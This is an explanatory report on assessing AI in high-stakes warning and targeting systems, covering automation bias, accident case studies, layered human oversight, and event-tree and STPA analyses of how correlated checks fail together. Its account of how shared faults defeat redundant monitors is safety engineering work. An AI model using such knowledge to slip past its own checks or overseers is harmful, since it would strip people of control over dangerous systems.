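Officers' loss of skill at the warning centre would matter most if the model failed or an attacker disabled it. The assessor can test for this every few months by having officers classify recordings with the model switched off. The centre should hold the first test before it installs the model, because it can't measure a later decline without a baseline.

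### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that track incoming aircraft and missiles and can fire at them without a human command. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares them to show how two organisations can use similar automation very differently.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Can identify targets and fire, though a person can intervene | Much the same |
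| Doctrine | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Preferred human decisions, with several sailors helping to identify each target |
| Training | Critics said it relied on rote drills instead of judgement | A 1991 manual warned that identification equipment could malfunction |
| Notable failure | Mistook friendly forces for enemies in 2003 | The crew shot down an airliner in 1988 |

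During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which involved coalition aircraft and killed three people. In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved the shot. The requirement for human approval didn't help because the Army had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, which had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, and they weren't in the habit of questioning it.

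The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake. Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels and had warnings of a possible attack, reported a descending military aircraft. They shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people.

Two disasters can't show which approach is safer, and neither gives a failure rate. The Navy manual is also weak evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned, because it dates from three years after the incident. It tells sailors to seek more information when a contact doesn't identify itself, but adds that if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". An assessor should look for similar defaults at the warning centre, because they determine what a cautious officer does when the second site doesn't answer the phone.

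### Which remedies work

Training has some support, though the content matters. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students one of three kinds of instruction, with these average results:

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| You must check it | 3.31 |
| You must check it, and this is how people over-rely on such aids | 2.59 |

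Only the third group made significantly fewer errors of commission, but its members still followed about 43 percent of the wrong directives. None of the instructions reduced errors of omission. Neither displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive nor adding a second person had a measurable effect on either kind of error. The second result is a reason not to assume that two officers at the same screen are two independent checks.

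Holding operators accountable may not help much. Mosier and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase operators' trust in wrong recommendations. A fluent explanation of why the refinery fire looks like a launch could make the false alarm more persuasive. It would be more useful to show the officer data that could contradict the model, such as the radar track for the same place and time.

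Requiring operators to make their own judgement before they see the system's advice is promising, but there is less direct evidence for it. Participants in both aircraft-identification experiments did this, and the cadets then followed little of the wrong advice. Because every participant answered first, the experiments can't show how much the procedure helped.

To measure errors of omission, someone has to independently judge events that the model doesn't flag. At the warning centre, an analyst who couldn't see the model's scores could classify all 10,000 events a year. At five minutes each, this would take 833 hours, or about two hours and 17 minutes a day. To keep the analyst alert through years of harmless events, the centre could add archived launches to a separate practice queue.

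Showing operators how uncertain a system is may change their behaviour without improving it. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The young civilians barely responded to the difference. The cadets' reaction was sensible, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it couldn't make them more accurate. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests showing radiologists the probability of each output, but the mammography experiment did not test this. A displayed probability can help only if the model is well calibrated for the kind of event on the screen.

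The evidence is strongest for explaining automation bias to operators and weakest for just telling them to be careful. For the warning centre, the best measure is probably the blind review of every event, because no instruction or prompt in Skitka's experiment reduced omissions. The centre would still have to test whether its analysts found launches that the model missed.

### What an overseer needs

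*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that must reduce the likelihood and severity of harm. Overseers must understand the system well enough to recognise when to act and have enough control to act effectively. They also need time, suitable training and clearly assigned duties. If they are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so, the organisation has only an illusion of control.

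The duty officer meets some of these conditions, but can't see why the model scored a fire at 0.83 and has no reason to look for a launch it scored at 0.75. Better training would not solve the second problem.

Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of oversight. The officer would handle individual alarms in real time. An engineer would look for patterns over weeks, such as a cluster of false alarms from one industrial district, and could have the model retrained. Someone outside the team would check that both were doing their jobs and could order changes.

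An assessor can examine the first layer on an ordinary night shift by timing how long the officer takes to reach the second site and asking what the officer would do if nobody answered. The other two layers leave records. If the engineer has reported the same cluster of false alarms three times and nobody has changed the model, the engineer can monitor the system but cannot control it.

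## What accidents and near misses show about combined failures

An assessor can test the data, model and operators separately, but in a serious accident faults in all three may combine. Six cases show how this happens. The three oldest are false nuclear alarms that did not involve machine learning.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the North American air-defence headquarters, displayed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from a test scenario that had somehow reached the live system. Other US command posts received the same false data, so comparing screens with them would have seemed to confirm the attack. Officers instead checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes.

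In June 1980, a failing computer chip put wrong missile counts into warning messages, and bomber crews started their engines. But there were signs of a false alarm. The number of missiles on the displays kept changing, the command posts' screens disagreed, and the sensors showed no attack.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false. He had no second sensor to check this in time, and reasoned partly that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He was right, but the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a small real attack. Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that people who want a "human in the loop" of nuclear decisions probably imagine someone like Petrov.

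### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. A safety driver sat at the wheel while software drove the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cabin video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

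The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the same two predictions |
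| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the record of where she had been, so it usually treated her as stationary. If a classification lasted long enough, the software treated her as travelling along a lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. It therefore tracked her for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross in front of the car.

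A correct prediction when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, would have left the car enough room to stop. The car was then about 50 metres away and, at 44.6 mph, needed about 42 metres to stop. Uber had limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the braking could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking. It would travel about 26 metres in that time and another 16 metres before stopping.

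The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away, and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not sound an alert when the delay began.

After the delay, the software still could not avoid the crash within its braking limits. Its design did not allow maximum braking just to make a crash less severe, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and began slowing the car gently. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

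Removing only the delay would have helped little. If the car had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact under the same limits, it would still have hit at about 35 mph. The misclassifications, the rule about discarding past positions and the braking limits all contributed.

The safety driver was the main safeguard against such errors. For 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, she had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her last long glance began six seconds before the crash and lasted about five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes.

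The safety driver had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. That record may have made constant attention seem unnecessary. The automation bias experiments found the same problem with reliable aids. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking system, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With its system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate how well the system would have worked, but they suggest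 that Uber had disabled a valuable safeguard.

Investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. They said Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to address complacency contributed, as did the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes and to brake hard even if a crash is unavoidable. It also left Volvo's braking system on.

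### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike was the deadliest reported in the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

Unlike the Tempe crash, the strike has no published investigation. The US military began investigating it in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that in July members of Congress were still asking for the results.

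In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) attributed the quoted phrase in its title to the internal investigation and reported that US officials knew within hours that their forces were responsible. Press TV is an Iranian state outlet, so its account needs particular caution. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.

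Reported death tolls also differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* estimates that 120 children died. Keating's total of more than 150 people, mostly children, is compatible with that figure, which counts only children. Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) reports 168 civilian deaths. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying CNN, reports more than 170 deaths.

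The causes are known mainly from press reports. The Los Angeles Times published the most detailed one, which The Decoder summarises. US intelligence had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and noted it in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and commanders never received the note.

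That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. According to CNN's sources, cited by Military Times, US Central Command drew up the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

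Palantir's Maven Smart System helped select targets in the campaign. According to Defense One (2026), Maven generates targets by comparing military databases with other information, matches weapons to those targets and assesses the damage after a strike. Such comparisons can't correct an old entry if the newer information is in a database that Maven doesn't search. No published evidence shows whether Maven proposed the school or a person had already put it on a target list.

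The role of Anthropic's Claude, a language model used within Maven, is also unclear. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who confirmed that Claude was used in the attack on Iran, but the Pentagon had not explained exactly how. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know in June what part, if any, Claude had played in the school strike.

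Palantir denies that its software was to blame and says there is no evidence of a fault in it, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The software could be free of faults even if Maven did recommend the school, because a system that works as designed can still produce a wrong recommendation from an outdated record.

Palantir has nevertheless changed the system. Keating describes upgrades intended to make it recheck the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. That should help when a newer record is available, but it would not find a note in a tool the system isn't connected to. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancy to a person. This could have revealed the school, though public maps also contain errors and an enemy could exploit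 a rule that relied on them.

The speed of the campaign left little time for late checks. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If a proper check took one analyst an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 42 analysts working 24 hours without a break.

But the military could have done some of this checking before the first day. The analyst's note had existed for about seven years, and the military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for confirming that the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is unclear whether Central Command used it for these targets. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Speed may explain why nobody caught the error at the last moment, but it does not explain why the database entry was wrong.

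### The false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed another case for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* gives the fullest summary of CNN's account. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst didn't notice the mistake, used AI again to put the text into the standard format, and sent it up the chain of command, where it looked like any other report. Aircraft were already in the air and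 boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely and stopped the operation.

The story depends on four anonymous sources. Many outlets repeated it, but those summarised here all relied on CNN, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. They also disagree on some details:

- Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's text, in which officials "dug deeper" and found that a special operations analyst had used a chatbot.
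- The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering the use of AI. This may be a misreading of CNN's sentence, where the analyst is the person who wrote the report.
- The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst instead of the chatbot.
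- Keating points out that CNN's report doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light.

This last gap matters most to an assessor. If a standard review before every boarding caught the error, it would have a fair chance of catching the next one, but if an official happened to ask an awkward question, catching it was mostly luck. CNN's sources mentioned similar earlier errors and a lack of common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection, which makes luck seem more likely.

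It is also uncertain how close the incident came to causing a war. One source believed the report "almost started a war", but boarding a ship would not necessarily have led to fighting. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

### Patterns in the cases

Signs of uncertainty can be lost as information passes through a system. In Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of the object ahead, a sign that it couldn't identify it. But its route planning used only the latest label, and the driver received no warning that the labels were changing. The chatbot's mistaken conclusion about the ship became an ordinary intelligence report, with nothing to show that it came from a chatbot. In Minab, the target database apparently still described the site as a naval facility years after an analyst had found evidence against that description.

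Shanahan warns that AI may create false confidence in the information that reaches nuclear decision-makers. The fictional warning centre should therefore tell national leaders that a model raised the alarm, how old the comparison data are and which checks the officer could not complete, rather than reporting only that "satellites detect a launch".

Counting one source twice can inflate an estimate of risk. Suppose commanders think there is a one-in-101 chance that a ship is carrying nuclear parts, which is odds of 1 to 100. They then receive a report that is ten times as likely to appear if the cargo is nuclear as if it isn't. The odds rise to 1 to 10, or about 9 percent. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise them to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. If the second report only repeats the first, the probability should stay at about 9 percent.

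A reader of the analyst's report on the ship could have made this mistake by taking it as a person's judgement backed by AI analysis, when the analyst had merely passed on the chatbot's answer. The published accounts don't establish that anyone did. Similarly, repeated reviews of the Minab building may have added little if each reviewer began with the same old classification. In 1979, the matching screens had a single source, and officers found the error only by checking the sensors directly.

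Both cases left too little time to check. The Tempe software spent one of its last 1.2 seconds waiting, and officials examined the report about the ship only when the operation was about to begin. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports testimony to Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

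All three recent cases offered an earlier and easier opportunity to prevent the harm than the final moments did. Uber could have tested how its software predicted the path of someone crossing between junctions. Military staff could have linked the analyst's note to the target database at any time in seven years. The analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest before writing the report. An assessor should look for these early checks first, because the last person in the chain may have only seconds to act. Giving that person more time would also help.

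### Whether AI mattered

Perhaps these were ordinary organisational failures that happened to involve AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign took this view of the Minab strike. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer quoted by Keating, says there were always bad intelligence officers who failed to question where their information came from.

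Past incidents give some support to the view that combined failures are not unique to machine learning. The false alarms of 1979 to 1983 came from conventional computers and sensors, without any learned model. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after officials relied on outdated maps and databases. Patriot crews fired on friendly aircraft long before anyone put a language model into a targeting system.

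A fairer test is whether each failure would probably have happened without the AI. For Minab, the central error could easily have happened anyway. A human planner using the same database would have found the same naval facility, and better algorithms would not have supplied the missing note. On the published evidence, old data and poor record-keeping explain the choice of target better than a fault in a model.

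AI may still have increased the danger by increasing the number of targets. Suppose one target in 200 is wrong. Planners who prepare 100 a day without AI will select a wrong target about once every two days. If AI raises the number to 1,000 a day and the error rate stays the same, they will select about five wrong targets a day. Reviewers would have to do ten times as many checks to maintain the same standard. These figures are invented, and nobody has published a comparison showing how many targets US planners could have prepared without Maven.

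The argument is weaker for the Chinese ship. According to CNN's sources, the false claim came from the chatbot, so this report would probably not have existed without the chatbot. The analyst might have misread the manifest in another way, and a stricter organisation might have caught the error sooner. But Schneider also says AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from, which fits this case well.

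The Tempe crash falls somewhere in between. Uber's weak safety culture was an organisational failure, and the driver's inattention would have been dangerous in any car. But the software was driving this one, and its inability to recognise a pedestrian made her attention necessary. The rule that discarded past positions was also a design choice, separate from the classifier. Testing the classifier alone might have revealed the wrong labels but not their effect on the car's path.

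Even when an accident is blamed on the organisation, the model still matters, because installing a model is more dangerous in an organisation that keeps poor records or trains its staff badly. Testing the same model in a well-run laboratory would not reveal this added danger.

The table compares all six cases. The entries for Minab and the Chinese ship depend largely on press reports.

| Case | What was wrong in the data | What the system did | What people did | What stopped the chain or failed to |
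|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data reached the live system | Displayed a large attack at several command posts | Checked with the sensor sites | The sensors showed no attack |
| United States, 1980 | A failing chip put wrong numbers into messages | Displayed changing numbers of missiles | Prepared bombers, but questioned the displays | The displays disagreed and the sensors showed no attack |
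| Soviet Union, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds resembled launches | Reported five missiles | Petrov judged the alarm false | One officer's judgement |
| Tempe, 2018 | The sensors worked, but the software discarded past positions | Misclassified a pedestrian and delayed braking | The driver looked away, and Uber had disabled Volvo's braking | Every safeguard failed or was off |
| Minab, 2026 | An old database entry, with the correction in an unconnected tool | Maven sped up targeting, but its role in this strike is unknown | Reviewed the building without updating its entry | No check caught the error, and it is unclear whether vetting took place |
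| Chinese ship, 2026 | No known fault in the source data | A chatbot misidentified the cargo | The analyst passed on the answer and commanders prepared to board | Officials examined the report just in time, for reasons that remain unclear |

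## Estimating the combined risk and deciding on use

Separate tests of the data, the model and the officer don't show how often every check would fail on the same alarm. In the fictional warning system, the government's limit of a one in 100,000 chance a year that a false alarm leads to a nuclear launch applies to the whole chain. Nuclear engineers calculate such figures with event trees. *Event tree*, a glossary entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a diagram that starts with an initiating event and branches wherever a safety system could succeed or fail. Each path ends in either a safe recovery or a damaged reactor core.

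After multiplying the probabilities along each path, analysts add the results for all paths that lead to the same outcome, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains. Saltini and Pan sketch a tree for nuclear command, without assigning probabilities to its branches. It begins when an AI system hallucinates a threat. Redundant systems might correct the data, or operators might check it against the original source, and accidental escalation follows only if every guardrail fails.

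### A tree for the warning system

The figures in this example are invented. The warning model raises ten false alarms a year, and each has to get past three checks. A second model, from another supplier, scores the event again using data from a different satellite. The duty officer then decides whether to report it. Finally, a conference of senior commanders decides whether to treat the report as an attack.

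| Check | False alarms arriving per year | Share it misses | False alarms getting through per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| Duty officer | 0.1 | 1 in 20 | 0.005 |
| Commanders' conference | 0.005 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000005 |

The whole calculation is

10 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000005

or 5 in a million a year, which is half the limit. The tree counts every false alarm that passes the conference as a launch. That is pessimistic, because a national leader could still decide to wait.

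The result is only as accurate as the three miss rates. If each were three times higher, the risk would be 27 times higher and well over the limit. The officer's figure could come from simulator tests, but supporting the figure for the conference would require about 3,000 flawless rehearsals, which would take 58 years at one a week. The NRC's backgrounder recommends giving a range of values for each outcome instead of a single number.

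### When one fault defeats several checks

Multiplying the three rates is correct only if each one applies to the alarms that actually reach that check. In symbols,

P(all fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B failed)

The tree used the rate at which the officer misses ordinary false alarms. But both models use the same register of industrial sites, and the officer's map displays it too, so one error in the register can affect all three. Suppose one false alarm in ten comes from such an error, for example a missing refinery. The second model confirms half of these alarms. The officer reports half of the confirmed alarms, because the two models' results agree and the map shows nothing there that could burn.

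| | Ordinary false alarms | False alarms from the corrupted register |
|---|---|---|
| Number per year | 9 | 1 |
| Second model misses | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Duty officer misses | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 |
| Commanders' conference misses | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected launches per year | 0.0000045 | 0.00025 |

The total risk is 0.0002545 a year, or about 2.5 in 10,000. This is about 50 times the first estimate and 25 times the limit. The corrupted register causes 10 percent of the false alarms but 98 percent of the risk.

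Using more accurate averages would not fix the first tree. Over all ten alarms, the second model misses 5.9 percent and the officer would miss 9.5 percent. Multiplying those averages gives 5.6 in 100,000, which is less than a quarter of the true figure because the two checks tend to fail on the same alarms.

The second model also changes which alarms the officer sees. In an average year it confirms 0.09 ordinary false alarms and 0.5 caused by the corrupted register, so about 85 percent of the false alarms on which both models agree come from this shared fault. An officer who checks less carefully when the models agree therefore gives less scrutiny to the alarms that most need it.

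Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The NRC defines it as the failure of multiple, usually identical, systems or components for a shared reason, and warns that hidden design defects can survive rigorous testing. Such a failure can disable a safety function or activate one when nothing is wrong. Under NRC guidance, that false activation counts as an initiating event. The corrupted register does both, because it triggers the alarm and weakens the checks on it.

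The answer depends heavily on how many alarms share the fault. The next table changes only that assumption:

| Share of false alarms from the corrupted register | Yearly risk of a launch | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.5 in 10,000 | 25 times higher |
| 1 in 100 | 3 in 100,000 | 3 times higher |
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 100,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.5 in a million | Lower |

At ten false alarms a year, a share of one in 500 means one such fault every 50 years. To show that the share is that low, the centre would need about 1,500 alarms without such a fault, or 150 years of records, so it would learn more from auditing the register.

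Reactor operators have real data on shared failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe a US database from which analysts calculate

αₖ = (failure events that disable exactly k components) / (all failure events)

for a group of similar components. For pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is about 1 percent. If each pump failed to start once in 1,000 attempts, independence would make a double failure a one-in-a-million event. The shared failures alone make it about ten times likelier.

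American reactors had 164 recorded common-cause failures from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for safety but, as Ma and colleagues point out, it makes the rates harder to estimate. They also advise against using such percentages when one digital fault disables several different functions. Analysts should instead represent that dependence explicitly in the plant model, as was done for the register in the second calculation.

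### How often different models make the same mistake

Correcting the register would not make the two models independent, even though they come from different suppliers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying two more accurate models may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more likely to be shared.

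Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10 and 5 percent, models with independent errors would both be wrong 0.5 percent of the time. If the weaker model also erred on every case the better model got wrong, both would be wrong 5 percent of the time. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 2.5 percent.

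Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.25 to 0.28 between pairs of language models. In the corrupted-register example, the correlation between the second model's errors and the officer's is 0.29. The example is not extreme by this standard, although an officer and a sensor model might behave differently from two language models.

Choosing models from different families helped little. In one test, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. In another version of the test, that share rose slightly. The models' individual accuracy mattered at least as much as their differences.

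Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with an expected 99.99 percent if they had been independent. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

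Assessors who test the checks only two at a time can also underestimate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 5.2 percent of a set of maths problems, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 percent. The 5.2 percent figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems. Even so, assessors should run every check on the same cases if they have the resources.

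Combining models by majority vote can give less accurate answers than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting gives no way to tell which one.

Redundancy can still be useful, though. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which people independently wrote versions of a program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. This time AI agents wrote 48 versions, all of which passed a 200-case screening test. Two or more versions failed together in 429 of a million further cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures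 came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

A majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 percent of the possible trios had no failures. If the versions had failed independently, the average for a trio would have been below one. Voting was therefore worthwhile, but an event tree that assumed independence would have greatly overstated its value.

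In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) studied why models share errors and described how hospitals that train dosage models on similar public data could all prescribe wrong doses at once. In their experiments, models of similar design made similar errors on the same data. Some image models with very different designs had only weakly correlated errors, but correlations were more widespread among language models. The models were small or only lightly trained, but the results support choosing a second model that differs from the first in design as well as training data.

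None of these studies tested missile-warning models. The centre could measure how correlated its two models' errors are by running both on the same labelled events, including some with deliberately faulty entries in a test copy of the register. The officer should take the same test, first with the models' outputs visible and then with them hidden. If the officer catches faulty entries only when the outputs are hidden, they are not an independent check in normal use.

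### Looking for unsafe interactions

An accident can also happen when every part of the system works as its designers intended. Suppose the centre lowers its alarm threshold during a crisis, as its rules require. More alarms appear, and headquarters raises the alert level, as its own rules require. The other country sees this and moves its missiles, which produces more heat signals and more alarms. The event tree has no branch for this loop because no part has failed.

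The engineer Nancy Leveson developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find such problems. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that the method treats accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than a chain of component failures. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply STPA to systems that contain AI and note that harm can occur even if every component behaves as intended.

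An analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as a mistaken nuclear launch, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as leaders wrongly believing an attack is under way. Next, the analyst diagrams who controls what and what feedback each controller receives, then identifies when each control action would be unsafe. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could arise and writes a constraint to prevent it.

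For the officer's decision to report an alarm, the third and fourth steps might produce this:

| How the action could be unsafe | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The officer reports when there is no attack | Both models and the map rely on the same faulty register entry | The screen must show which sources the models share |
| The officer doesn't report a real attack | Neither model flags the launch | The radar crew must be able to alert the officer directly |
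| The report comes too late | The officer keeps phoning a second site that doesn't answer | After four minutes, the officer must report the alarm as unconfirmed |
| The officer's correction is incomplete | A withdrawal reaches headquarters but not the bomber bases | Every recipient must acknowledge a withdrawal |

Constraints can also cover changes to the system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives an example for advanced AI, where safeguards must at least match a model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If they no longer do, the organisation must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or limit the model. At the warning centre, the same rule would also guard against function creep.

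STPA takes a lot of expert labour, which is why its main users are industries such as aviation, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025). It is also a worst-case method, so it can identify a dangerous sequence of events without indicating whether to expect it once a year or once in a million years.

| | Event tree | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A probability to compare with the limit | A list of unsafe actions and constraints |
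| What it misses | Feedback loops, and any path or shared cause that the analysts left out | How likely each problem is |
| How it can mislead | A precise figure may rest on guesses | A long list may bury the most urgent problem |

The two methods work best when STPA is done before the tree. An analyst who traced the feedback to both models and the officer would find the register in three places in the diagram, and could then add it to the tree. Both methods still depend on what the analysts know. If nobody knows that the second supplier licensed the register from the first, neither method will reveal it.

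### Accept, restrict, add, slow or refuse

An estimate 25 times over the limit rules out accepting the system as it stands. The assessor can recalculate the tree for each alternative:

| Verdict | What changes | Yearly risk of a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Nothing | 2.5 in 10,000 |
| Slow the decision | The officer gets ten minutes instead of five and misses 1 in 10 corrupted-register alarms instead of 1 in 2 | 5.5 in 100,000 |
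| Add an independent source | A separate radar crew must also confirm each alarm, and wrongly confirms 1 in 100 | 2.5 in a million |
| Restrict the task | The model sorts events for analysts but can't raise an alarm | Needs a new tree |
| Refuse | The centre keeps its present methods | Depends on those methods |

More time greatly reduces the risk but still leaves it about five times too high. It also takes five minutes from leaders who have only 20 in a real attack. Cleaning up the register until it caused only one false alarm in 100 would still leave the risk three times too high.

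Only the radar crew brings the estimate below the limit, and only if its errors are unrelated to the models' errors. To keep them unrelated, the crew would need its own sensors and could not have access to the register, and it should reach a judgement before seeing the models' results. If the crew wrongly confirmed 1 in 20 of these alarms instead of 1 in 100, the risk would again exceed the limit.

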